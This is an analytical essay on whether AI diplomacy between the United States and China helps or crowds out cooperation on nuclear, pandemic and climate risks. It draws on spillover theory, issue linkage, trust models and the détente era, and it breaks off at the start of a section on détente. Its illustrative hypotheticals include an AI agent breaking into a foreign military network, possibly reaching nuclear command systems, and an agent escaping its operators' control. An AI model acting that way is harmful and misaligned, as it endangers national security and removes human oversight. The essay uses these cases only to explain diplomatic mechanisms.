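# Whether AI diplomacy builds or crowds out cooperation on other catastrophic risks

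## What is AI diplomacy, and how could it affect cooperation on other catastrophic risks?

AI diplomacy means official or semi-official talks between governments about the risks and rules of advanced artificial intelligence. It is only a few years old, and it draws on the same leaders, ministries and sometimes meeting rooms as the much older diplomacy about nuclear weapons, epidemics and the climate. AI and nuclear weapons both came up at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi Jinping met Donald Trump there and urged both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, the two met Vladimir Putin, and all three promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's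 *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

Talks about AI may have helped produce the nuclear promise, since US and Chinese officials who have learnt to discuss one dangerous technology might find it easier to discuss another. Or the presidents may simply have been on good terms that month and would have promised nuclear talks even if nobody had mentioned AI. AI diplomacy could also reduce cooperation on other catastrophic risks, because leaders have limited time and foreign ministries have a limited number of negotiators. Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a global scale, here mainly nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change.

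### The forms AI diplomacy takes

Talks between the United States and China matter most because companies in those two countries build the leading AI models. The two governments held their first talks specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, issued a statement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (the "human-control statement"). In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (the "AI incident channel"), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a line is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapon or technology. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) see the plan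 for the line as a starting point for wider work on reducing AI risk.

None of this amounts to a treaty, and accounts of what the presidents have agreed vary in strength. After Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said, more loosely, that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

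Governments and AI companies have met at a series of international AI summits, starting at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the statements they sign at these summits are not binding. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance that is open to every member state.

AI diplomacy also includes meetings that governments do not formally attend. In Track 2 talks, scientists, retired officers and other non-officials from different countries discuss what their governments might later agree to. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also take part but speak unofficially.

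The form of AI diplomacy matters because each form uses different resources. A bilateral summit takes an hour of a president's time and months of work by a few senior aides. A UN process takes staff time from every delegation, including those with three or four diplomats to cover the whole UN agenda. Track 2 talks rely largely on charitable funding and professors' spare time. They use very little of ministries' resources, but the foundations that fund them may also fund nuclear or pandemic work.

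### What manages the other risks

The main nuclear institutions are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the arms treaties between the United States and Russia, and the P5 process, which is a series of talks among the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain). All are in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the NPT's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. The P5 process has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). For pandemics, states rely on the World Health Organization and its rules for reporting outbreaks. Its members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but put off the hardest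 part, on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them, and the United States withdrew from the organisation in January 2026. Climate diplomacy runs through the UN climate convention of 1992 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own targets and report on them. The United States also left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, its second withdrawal.

AI diplomacy might help where institutions for managing other catastrophic risks are weak. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War treaty model can work among three nuclear peers and suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on the momentum behind managing AI. But weak institutions are also less able to use what AI diplomacy produces. For example, nuclear negotiators can't take up a good idea from the AI talks if they aren't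 meeting.

### Spillover, crowding out and the net effect

Spillover occurs when cooperation on one issue causes cooperation on another that would not otherwise have happened. Two governments that sign an AI agreement in spring and a nuclear one in autumn have not shown spillover if they would have signed the nuclear one anyway. Spillover differs from issue linkage, a bargaining tactic in which a government makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement or conduct on another. Linkage can either produce cooperation or block it.

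The overlap between AI and nuclear forces suggests what spillover might look like. Perry World House argues that concern about AI has already brought modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms control formats, and that the obstacles to further progress are real but often overstated. AI changes quickly, but militaries adopt it slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. Much of the technology began in commercial companies, so some of the standards and testing practices are already public and are easier to write into an agreement than the details of a classified programme.

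*STRATDELA Issue 47 (semi-special)* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), published three days before Shenzhen, took nearly the opposite view. It called the AI issue overhyped and doubted that any country would open its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn, direct and give orders to nuclear forces, to inspection. It also expected well-meaning slogans about AI to irritate governments more than reassure them. The newsletter is probably right about inspection, but its objection has much less force against measures that reveal nothing about NC3, such as a shared definition of human control or a phone line. The point about irritation still matters, because it means AI talks could slightly worsen nuclear relations.

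An agreement about AI in nuclear command is both AI diplomacy and, at least in a small way, nuclear diplomacy. The existence of the human-control statement therefore cannot settle whether one helped the other. The two governments' next steps on nuclear weapons are better evidence.

Crowding out is the opposite effect, in which work on one issue reduces the time, staff or money that another would otherwise have received. Nuclear diplomacy looks vulnerable to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said that progress on nuclear risk needs sustained dialogue among diplomatic, political and military experts. Talks on military AI call for many of the same experts, who take years to train.

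Spillover and crowding out can happen together. Suppose the AI incident channel works well, and the officers who staff it become the people whom both capitals ring about a missile test. Nuclear cooperation gains. Suppose also that a small country's health attaché in Geneva spends three weeks preparing for an AI summit in place of a negotiation on pathogen samples. Pandemic cooperation loses, and it loses in the same month and because of the same wave of interest in AI. So it makes little sense to ask for a single verdict on AI diplomacy. The effect has to be worked out risk by risk, and for each one a simple account will do:

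*Net effect on a risk = cooperation carried over + new resources attracted − time, staff and money displaced*

Each term is a difference from what would have happened without AI diplomacy. "Resources attracted" are people or money that work on the other risk would not have received without alarm about AI, such as a grant to study whether AI could help someone design a pathogen. The cooperation carried over can be negative if the irritation that STRATDELA expected occurs.

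Suppose a foreign ministry has ten people working on nuclear arms control and moves two of them to AI. Parliament, worried about AI, funds five new posts, one of which goes to someone who works on AI in nuclear command. The ministry has displaced two people from nuclear work and attracted one, leaving it one person short. Whether that is a real loss depends on whether the AI talks brought back anything useful, such as a responsive contact in Beijing, and on what the two who moved would otherwise have been doing.

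How much AI diplomacy crowds out other cooperation depends partly on what the diplomats working on AI would otherwise be doing. Washington and Beijing have not held nuclear arms control talks since November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Their officials have since talked quietly on the sidelines of other meetings about alleged Chinese nuclear tests, but there has been no negotiation to staff. Reassigning a nuclear diplomat to AI would still mean losing some preparation, expertise and readiness for when talks resume, but it would do much less harm than taking one away from talks already under way. Crowding out should therefore hurt most where another negotiation is under way and short of people.

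The terms have no common unit, so one can't subtract three staff-years of work from the value of a hotline. The account works as a checklist that helps people consider both the gains and the losses.

### The common-cause problem

These effects are hard to measure, mainly because the overall state of relations between governments affects both AI diplomacy and nuclear diplomacy. Leaders meet more often and agree to more things when relations improve, including on AI and nuclear weapons, and both sets of talks can stop when relations worsen. Someone who looked only at the talks would see them progress and stall together, and might wrongly conclude that one was causing the other.

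The thaw of 2026 shows how strongly good relations can encourage cooperation across many issues. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third that year, part of what *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) called a "fragile rapprochement". The earlier two had produced a framework for tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods, an extended trade truce and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. At the September meeting, the governments announced the AI incident channel together with faster work on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi also praised cooperation against narcotics and online fraud, and the two sides agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Talks about AI are not a plausible reason for China's greater help on narcotics. If good relations can produce that cooperation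 without AI talks, they can produce a nuclear dialogue too.

Talks can also freeze over disputes unrelated to their subject, and the Arms Control Association describes two such cases. The US and China held a nuclear meeting in November 2023, the same month that Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California to start government talks on AI. China then declined to continue the nuclear talks, citing US arms transfers to Taiwan. The US government had earlier broken off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia, after three meetings under Biden, because of the invasion of Ukraine.

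A common cause can also look like crowding out. The Trump administration took the United States out of the World Health Organization and, in the same year, made deals on AI with China, so a chart would show cooperation on AI rising as cooperation on health fell. But Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and the size of US dues.

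A thaw in relations might make cooperation on other risks possible, and AI talks might still be what brings it about. There are too few cases to separate the two effects statistically, so the evidence has to come from the details of each case.

### Four tests

Four tests help show whether diplomacy on one issue affected cooperation on another, or whether both changed because overall relations improved or worsened. They are the timing of the changes, whether the two efforts shared people or channels, what participants say, and whether cooperation survives when relations worsen. The tests apply equally to the détente of the 1970s, the US–China climate partnership and the AI talks since 2023.

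Timing is the easiest to check. If AI talks caused cooperation on another risk, that cooperation must have begun after the talks did, and ideally soon after a particular step in them. As Reuters noted, Trump has wanted a three-way nuclear arms treaty since his first term. That was well before US and Chinese officials first met on AI, so the AI talks aren't needed to explain his wish for nuclear talks, though they might help explain China's willingness to join them. Timing can rule out a causal claim but can hardly confirm one, because in a year with many summits nearly any new cooperation will follow soon after some other event.

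Spillover also requires a connection between AI talks and talks on other risks. The same officials might handle both subjects, an AI hotline might carry a nuclear warning, or a working group on one subject might start taking questions about the other. Spillover is doubtful where the two subjects are handled by separate offices whose staff never talk to each other. One small warning sign is that the treasury secretary was the one who explained the military AI understanding after Shenzhen. If the Treasury leads on AI while diplomats and military officers lead on nuclear weapons, the only people who work on both may be the presidents and their closest aides.

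Participants sometimes know why a negotiation progressed, and they can reveal reasons that a communiqué would leave out. Their testimony is most useful when it is specific, such as who called whom or which draft was borrowed, and when they credit someone else's work. Politicians' ratings of their own diplomacy are weak evidence, as when Trump told NBC that the Shenzhen summit was a 12 on a scale of zero to ten.

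The hardest test is whether cooperation on another risk survives a downturn in relations. It is also the most direct check on whether a common cause, a thaw in relations, produced both the AI talks and the other cooperation. If that cooperation rests on habits and channels that the AI talks created, some of it should outlast the thaw, whereas cooperation that ends with the first quarrel probably depended on the thaw. The test is imperfect because real spillover can be too weak to withstand a crisis, and some cooperation survives for unrelated reasons. It also can't yet be applied to the agreements of 2026. The nuclear dialogue has no date, venue or agenda yet, as Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, and the US–China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

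If AI diplomacy crowds out cooperation on other catastrophic risks, work on those risks should shrink after AI work grows. The same people or budget lines should be involved in both changes, and those people should be able to name the work they dropped. If a dispute between governments halts AI meetings, some of the freed time should go back to nuclear, health or climate talks. If it doesn't, something other than AI was keeping people away from those talks.

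## How could cooperation on one risk spread to another?

Political scientists have described four main ways cooperation on one subject can lead to cooperation on another. One joint task can turn out to require another. Negotiators can trade concessions across subjects. A government that behaves well on one subject can earn trust on the next, and experts can carry ideas and working habits from field to field. Most of this theory grew out of the Cold War and the early years of European unification, and not all of it fits two rivals negotiating about AI.

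### Tasks that need other tasks

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany argued that governments should set up international agencies for practical jobs, such as running railways and shipping, instead of looking for a constitution to unite the world. Each job would determine the form of its agency. Mitrany believed that a growing system of such agencies, run by experts, could transform world politics (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, *Transformations in World Politics*, 2005). Scholars call his approach functionalism.

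Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's interest in practical tasks but gave politics a much larger role. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which had put two industries in six countries under a common authority, and asked why this cooperation might grow into something bigger. His approach became known as neofunctionalism. Later scholars sorted his answers into functional, political and cultivated spillover.

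Functional spillover occurs when governments can secure the goal of one agreement only by making another. A common market in coal and steel, for example, needs a transport policy that lets raw materials move easily between countries. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, give a later example. The European Community wanted people to move freely within its single market, but states are unlikely to give up checks at their internal borders unless checks at the external borders protect them equally well. So the members needed common rules on visas, and they also had reason to coordinate on asylum, because one country's strict policy would achieve little if its neighbour's was liberal.

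Political spillover works through people who come to expect more from joint action than from their own governments. Haas looked mainly at trade unions, businesses and parties, which he thought would support further integration once they had benefited from the first scheme. Leon Lindberg, the other leading neofunctionalist, paid more attention to officials. European committees brought thousands of national civil servants into frequent contact, and he expected many of them to start solving problems together instead of only defending national positions. Cultivated spillover comes from the staff of a shared institution. Officials of the European coal and steel authority, and later of the European Commission, brokered swaps of concessions in related fields and had an interest in extending their mandate.

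The AI incident channel between the United States and China could create functional pressure to involve nuclear officers. Suppose that an AI agent built in one country breaks into a military network in the other. To explain what happened, the officials on the line would have to discuss which systems the agent reached. If those include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), officers responsible for nuclear forces would have to join the call. After a second such incident, the two governments might well give those officers a permanent place on the line. Efforts to reduce AI and pandemic risks also depend on each other to some extent. Testing whether an AI model could help someone design a pathogen does less good if companies that make DNA to order don't screen their customers. The link with climate is weaker. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, but Washington and Beijing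 could keep all their promises on AI safety without agreeing on emissions.

Interdependence leads to spillover only if policymakers notice it and find it compelling. Niemann and Schmitter think this is more likely when policymakers care a lot about the original goal and when that goal depends heavily on action in other areas. Haas at first thought spillover would be more or less automatic. Critics attacked this assumption, and Niemann and Schmitter concede that the early theory never properly specified the conditions for spillover.

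Haas began to doubt his theory after the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the European Community in 1965 and 1966 by keeping French representatives away from its meetings, a boycott known as the "empty chair" crisis. By the 1970s, Haas was calling the theory obsolescent. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he rejected the assumptions that integration must end in a definable set of institutions and that governments would put ties with regional partners ahead of ties with outsiders. He also doubted that governments would keep advancing in small, separate steps, since they now seemed to be linking issues to avoid piecemeal solutions. European integration picked up again in the 1980s and eventually produced a common currency. In a new introduction to *The Uniting of Europe*, finished weeks before his death in 2003, Haas concluded that the theory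 was no longer obsolescent.

That recovery is of limited reassurance for AI diplomacy, because Haas found much weaker evidence outside Europe that cooperation spreads. For *Beyond the Nation State* (1964), he coded more than 40 years of labour conventions from the International Labour Organization (ILO). He expected to find that cooperation on labour standards had drawn governments into wider cooperation, but he found few such effects. Ruggie (2008), in *Beyond the nation state*, attributes this to the ILO's member governments, employers and workers lacking a common ideology and interests. They could agree on neutral technical services and little else. Most of the global cooperation that Haas examined remained "encapsulated", meaning it continued in its own field with few signs of spreading.

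Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's main opponent in this debate, objected more generally that success in "low politics", such as economic and social coordination, would have little or no effect on the "high politics" of national security. Haas replied that no clear line separated the two, and within Europe he was largely right. But the European states were already allies or partners, and most were democracies with organised interest groups that could push their governments towards joint solutions.

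The United States and China meet almost none of the conditions that Haas described. They have no joint commission whose staff could broker the next agreement, which rules out most cultivated spillover, although a UN secretariat might help a little. Few American or Chinese interest groups would gain from deeper AI cooperation between the two governments, and some AI companies would prefer restrictions on their foreign competitors. Lindberg was writing about thousands of officials, and the AI talks involve far fewer. Functional spillover is therefore the most plausible of the three kinds.

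Haas's own work raises a difficulty even for functional spillover. He thought international organisations solved problems best when their tasks were separable from national power and status. Yet a task that is easy to separate from everything else gives governments little reason to widen their cooperation. The ideal first task would be far from military rivalry but closely connected to other risks. AI is a poor match because both governments treat it as a source of national power. Narrower tasks within AI, such as reporting accidents or testing models for biological risks, fit better.

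Governments that feel functional pressure can also respond without widening their cooperation. Schmitter listed several other responses, including "spill-around", in which states create additional specialised bodies under their own control, and "spill-back", in which they withdraw from earlier commitments. If nuclear questions kept arising on the AI line, Washington and Beijing could open another small channel for them and give neither channel any authority. That would be a small gain for nuclear cooperation, but it would be unlikely to lead to anything further.

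### Package deals

Negotiators can discuss two subjects at once and trade concessions between them. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to explain why this can benefit everyone involved. Two countries with different priorities can each give way on the subject they care about less, much as two people can both gain by swapping goods.

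Suppose country A wants a rule requiring both governments to report serious accidents at their AI companies. The rule is worth +4 to A but −1 to B, which dislikes disclosure. B wants advance notice of missile tests, which is worth +3 to B and −1 to A.

| Agreement | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI measure alone | +4 | −1 |
| Nuclear measure alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |

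Suppose two countries are considering one measure on AI and another on nuclear weapons. Each measure would fail alone because one country would lose by accepting it, but together they would leave both countries better off. This is issue linkage, since each agreement depends on the other, but it would still produce nuclear cooperation that would not have happened without a negotiation on AI.

But if the AI measure were worth −4 to B, the package would leave B with −1, and B would refuse unless A offered something else. The package also depends on the two governments having different priorities. If both cared most about AI and both disliked the nuclear measure, they would have nothing to trade.

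Linkage can also rest on bargaining power rather than mutual gain. Tollison and Willett observed that most of the widely publicised linkage proposals at the time seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining power from one field into others. The Nixon administration, for example, pressed Japan to limit its textile exports while negotiating the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. A country that dominates AI chips could similarly demand nuclear concessions in return for access to the chips. It might get the concessions, but the other side would have reason to leave the arrangement as soon as it could.

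Sebenius (1983) argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Linking issues can therefore spread failure as well as success. He also warned that extra issues bring complexity, higher transaction costs and organisational problems. These would be serious in a package on AI and nuclear weapons. Negotiators would have to weigh the value of an accident report against that of a missile notification, and different ministries would probably control the two, each with its own reasons for refusing. Presidents outrank these ministries and could make such a trade, but they rarely have time to work out the details.

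The best statistical evidence on linkage comes from military alliances. Studies of linkage often look only at agreements that governments signed, so they can't show whether linkage made signing more likely. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, avoided this problem by collecting data on both failed and successful European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He used matching to compare negotiations in which someone offered trade benefits with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did, and found that the offers substantially increased the chance of agreement.

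In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast also looked at whether such deals hold, by studying buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently have been. These countries are in constant danger of invasion and struggle to keep their allies committed, so they are a hard test of whether linkage makes promises more credible. Poast concluded that adding trade provisions to an alliance did make its promises more credible.

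These results support the basic idea, but countries negotiating an alliance usually share an enemy and want the deal to work. The same limit applies to *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2008), which examines economic and security bargaining between Britain and Japan during their alliance of 1902 to 1923. Trade is also unusually easy to bargain over, because negotiators can adjust a tariff by a percentage point until the deal balances, while a promise about AI in nuclear command is much harder to adjust in small steps.

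Another problem is that pandemic and climate cooperation benefit even countries that contribute nothing. Tying this cooperation to a benefit that is easier to limit to contributors could attract more of them. But according to *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, linkage may increase the number of countries cooperating on the shared good while reducing the number cooperating on the issue tied to it. If countries had to cut emissions to take part in an AI testing network, for example, more of them might cut emissions, but others might leave the network, which would matter if dangerous AI systems could come from any country.

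A package can also fail between the first concession and the last. Suppose B starts reporting AI accidents in January and A is due to start giving notice of missile tests in June. By June, A has its +4, and keeping its promise would reduce that to +3. If A breaks its promise and B can't take back what it has disclosed, A keeps its +4 and B is left with −1. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* makes the general point that whoever moves first in such an exchange risks exploitation and must trust the other side. Governments can reduce the risk by splitting the exchange into small steps or by choosing benefits that either side can withdraw.

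### Trust and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust between enemies through Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One country announces a small conciliatory step in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond however it chooses. It keeps taking steps for a while even if the other country does nothing. If the other country does respond, the next step can be larger. Osgood insisted that the country taking the initiative keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons throughout. He also wanted the steps to range across fields and regions, so he expected goodwill in one field to count in others.

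A weakness of Osgood's proposal is that a hostile government can imitate any step small enough to be safe, so the other side may dismiss the step as propaganda. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how large a step has to be in a series of game-theoretic models, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In these models, a trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it, and neither side can see directly which type it faces.

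A simple version with made-up numbers shows why trust matters. A trustworthy state gets 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it refuses while the other cooperates, 2 if both refuse and 0 if it cooperates alone. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is trustworthy and will cooperate. Then:

*Expected value of cooperating = 4p*

*Expected value of refusing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2*

Cooperating is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is as likely to be trustworthy as not will therefore refuse, even though it would like to cooperate. If two trustworthy states both believe this, they will refuse and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get by cooperating.

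A costly signal can make them willing to cooperate. Imagine 200 possible rivals, of which 100 are trustworthy. All the trustworthy ones send the signal, but it is demanding enough that only a quarter of the others do. That makes 125 senders, 100 of them trustworthy, so a state that sees the signal should raise its belief that the sender is trustworthy from 0.5 to 100/125, or 0.8, which is above the 2/3 needed to make cooperation worthwhile. If all 200 would send the signal, seeing it leaves the belief at 0.5. With these payoffs and an even starting belief, a signal is enough only if fewer than half of the untrustworthy states would send it.

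The same arithmetic gives some support to Osgood's idea of a series of steps. A state that starts with a belief of 0.2 will reach only 0.5 after one signal of this strength, so it still won't cooperate. A second signal raises its belief to 0.8. This works only if the second step also requires a real sacrifice, because ten joint statements that any government would sign are no more convincing than one.

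Kydd's main historical example was Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions in the late 1980s went further than a Soviet leader bent on exploiting the West would probably have gone. In AI, a comparable signal might be a government reporting a serious accident at one of its own leading companies before anyone else found out, or letting foreign experts test a model it considered strategically important. A general statement that AI should be safe is a weak signal, because an untrustworthy government could easily make it too.

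Unverifiable statements can still be informative when the two sides want the same thing. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can be more precise the more closely the interests of sender and receiver align. Much later research on diplomacy draws on this result, according to *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024). A warning that an AI agent has escaped its operators' control is believable if both governments want to stop the agent. But the receiver learns about the agent from the warning, and much less about whether the sender would keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it.

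Whether trust earned on AI should affect beliefs about nuclear weapons depends on what the AI signal reveals. Suppose a state has raised its belief about its rival's conduct on AI to 0.8. If one underlying trait, such as a general willingness to keep bargains, governs conduct on both subjects, its belief about nuclear conduct should also rise to 0.8. If conduct on the two subjects has nothing in common, that belief should stay at 0.5. Let *c* be the chance that the same trait governs both:

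*Belief about nuclear conduct = 0.8c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.3c*

This exceeds 2/3 only when *c* is above about 0.56, so the state would have to think it more likely than not that good conduct on AI and good conduct on nuclear weapons have the same source.

The threshold is probably also higher for nuclear weapons, because misplaced trust could do far more damage. If a state that cooperates alone gets −6 rather than 0, its trust in the other side must exceed 8/9, or about 0.89. Trust of 0.8 from AI talks would fall short even if all of it carried over. Such trust is therefore more likely to help with modest nuclear steps, such as notifications and hotlines, than with cuts in weapons.

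A government that promptly discloses an embarrassing AI accident shows that it can get bad news out of a company and is willing to share it abroad. This is good evidence about how it might handle a disease outbreak, where the worst danger is that officials hide the first cases, but weaker evidence about whether it would hide missiles. Honesty of either kind doesn't help much with climate change if the main obstacle is the domestic cost of cutting emissions.

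Cooperation may also spread through personal trust. Two negotiators who have worked well together on AI may come to like each other and give each other the benefit of the doubt on nuclear weapons, whether or not their work on AI is good evidence of how the other side will behave there. This trust could be valuable in a crisis, but it is lost when the negotiator who holds it leaves.

### Expert networks and habits

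Technical experts often understand a risk before their governments do. John Ruggie coined the term "epistemic communities" in 1975, and Peter Haas gave the idea its best-known form in 1992. Haas defined them as networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments turn to these experts when a problem is technical and the consequences of a decision are uncertain. If experts in several countries give their governments similar advice, the governments may come to see their interests in similar ways.

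Emanuel Adler applied this idea to nuclear arms control in the same 1992 collection. In the late 1950s, American scientists and strategists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that two enemies could share an interest in preventing accidental war and surprise attack. They wanted to make both arsenals less vulnerable, so that neither side would feel pressure to fire first. Several of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration. Their ideas also reached Soviet scientists and officials, partly through the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Adler argued that these ideas helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible. The treaty limited missile defences and so left each superpower open to retaliation, an arrangement that most governments would have thought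 perverse 20 years earlier.

Adler's account is useful for thinking about AI because the community began in one country. American experts first persuaded their own government, which then took the ideas into negotiations, so a fully international consensus wasn't necessary at the start. The strategists were also reasoning about something that had never happened, in their case a war, as AI researchers do when they discuss losing control of advanced systems. But the strategists had direct access to people in power. Ernst Haas argued more generally that consensual knowledge "not acknowledged by government remains irrelevant". By that standard, even a very good joint statement by eminent Chinese and American scientists won't matter if their governments ignore it.

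AI may not yet have an epistemic community in Peter Haas's strict sense, because specialists agree on many technical points but disagree about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, what would cause them and whether governments should slow development. Cold War strategists also disagreed, but those who shaped arms control had a fairly coherent theory of what made deterrence stable. Without a similar theory, AI experts will find it hard to give several governments the same advice, let alone influence other fields.

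Agreement among experts doesn't settle who should bear the costs. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, a critique of research on epistemic communities, argues that asking only whether states cooperate draws attention away from how they divide the gains and how many possible gains they leave unrealised. Climate scientists in nearly every country agree that emissions must fall, but their governments have spent three decades arguing about whose should fall first. States that shared an understanding of pathogen risks would have a similar quarrel over who gets the vaccines.

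Expert networks can carry cooperation from AI to other risks only if some people or institutions work in both fields. The overlap is probably largest with nuclear strategy and biosecurity. Nuclear command specialists need to know how AI could affect warning and decision-making, and biosecurity specialists need to know whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative, work on nuclear and biological risks and have also taken up AI. The overlap with climate is likely to be much smaller, because using machine learning gives climate scientists little reason to attend a meeting on AI safety. Comparing the participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety with those in nuclear, health and climate dialogues would give a rough measure of overlap, but it would not show whether the people who attended both had carried ideas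 between them.

Much of the borrowing so far has gone from older fields to AI. Hotlines were part of nuclear diplomacy long before anyone suggested them for AI, scientists' dialogues on AI follow the example of the Pugwash conferences, and advocates of an international scientific panel on AI have often cited the UN's climate panel as a model. These examples are evidence that experts can move methods between fields, but they don't show that AI diplomacy has helped nuclear or climate cooperation. Some AI meetings may also depend on skills that older fields built up over decades.

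Habits of working together can spread from one risk to another without a shared theory. Officials who have learnt how their counterparts draft a text, whom those counterparts must consult and how long approval takes can use that knowledge on any subject. Ernst Haas thought early success could create habits of this kind, and he studied whether people applied lessons from one task to another. Lessons transfer most easily when the same officials move from one subject to the next.

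### What one should observe

Each mechanism would leave different evidence, which makes it possible to look for more than two agreements signed in the same year.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional spillover | AI officials meet a problem that they can't solve without another field, and governments widen the talks to deal with it | AI cooperation works, or stalls, without creating any need for the other agreement |
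| Political or cultivated spillover | Companies, officials or secretariat staff from the AI process campaign for the next agreement or broker it | Leaders arrange the next agreement with no involvement from these groups |
| Package deal | Negotiators trade two measures, each of which one side would have rejected alone | Both sides would have accepted each measure separately |
| Trust | A costly step on AI comes first, and the other government then takes a risk elsewhere that it had previously refused | Only cheap statements come first, or the government was already willing to take the risk |
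| Expert networks and habits | The same people, wording or procedures move from AI to the other field | The other field already had the idea, or AI took the idea from it |

The mechanisms should also differ in timing. A package deal should produce two agreements at about the same time, or on an agreed schedule. Functional spillover should follow a practical difficulty, and trust should follow a step that requires sacrifice, perhaps within months. Expert networks can take much longer. More than a decade passed between American strategists' early work on arms control and the treaty of 1972. A nuclear agreement soon after the first AI talks would therefore be weak evidence that a new community of AI experts had changed anyone's mind.

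Downturns in relations should also affect the mechanisms differently. If one side stops honouring its half of a package, the other has a reason to stop honouring its own, so both parts may fail together. Trust can vanish after one clear betrayal. A practical need to cooperate lasts as long as the problem does, although leaders may choose to ignore it. Experts can often keep meeting in Track 2 talks after official talks stop. If nuclear contacts survived a quarrel over Taiwan because officials still needed them to handle AI incidents, that would be good evidence of functional spillover.

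A general thaw in relations also improves cooperation on subjects unconnected to AI. Evidence that the AI talks mattered would therefore be a nuclear or health agreement that went further than cooperation on those other subjects, in an area where the AI talks had supplied the trade, the trust, the people or the need for an agreement.

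## Did the détente agreements on arms, health and the environment strengthen one another?

Détente was the easing of the Cold War between about 1969 and 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to manage their rivalry through summits, trade and agreements. It is a good case for studying spillover because the two governments signed accords on arms, health and the environment within days of one another, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later tested them all. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what officials wrote privately with what they told the public.

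Richard Nixon met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Moscow in May 1972. Their most important agreements came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each country to two missile-defence sites, and an Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

The two governments also signed four civil agreements, which Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, outlined in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972). The environmental agreement set up a joint committee to choose projects. The agreement on medical science and public health would begin with work on cancer, heart disease and environmental health. A third created a commission on science and technology, and the fourth planned for American and Soviet spacecraft to dock in orbit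 in 1975. Separately, the two navies agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, such as simulated attacks on each other's ships.

### Did the civil agreements help arms control?

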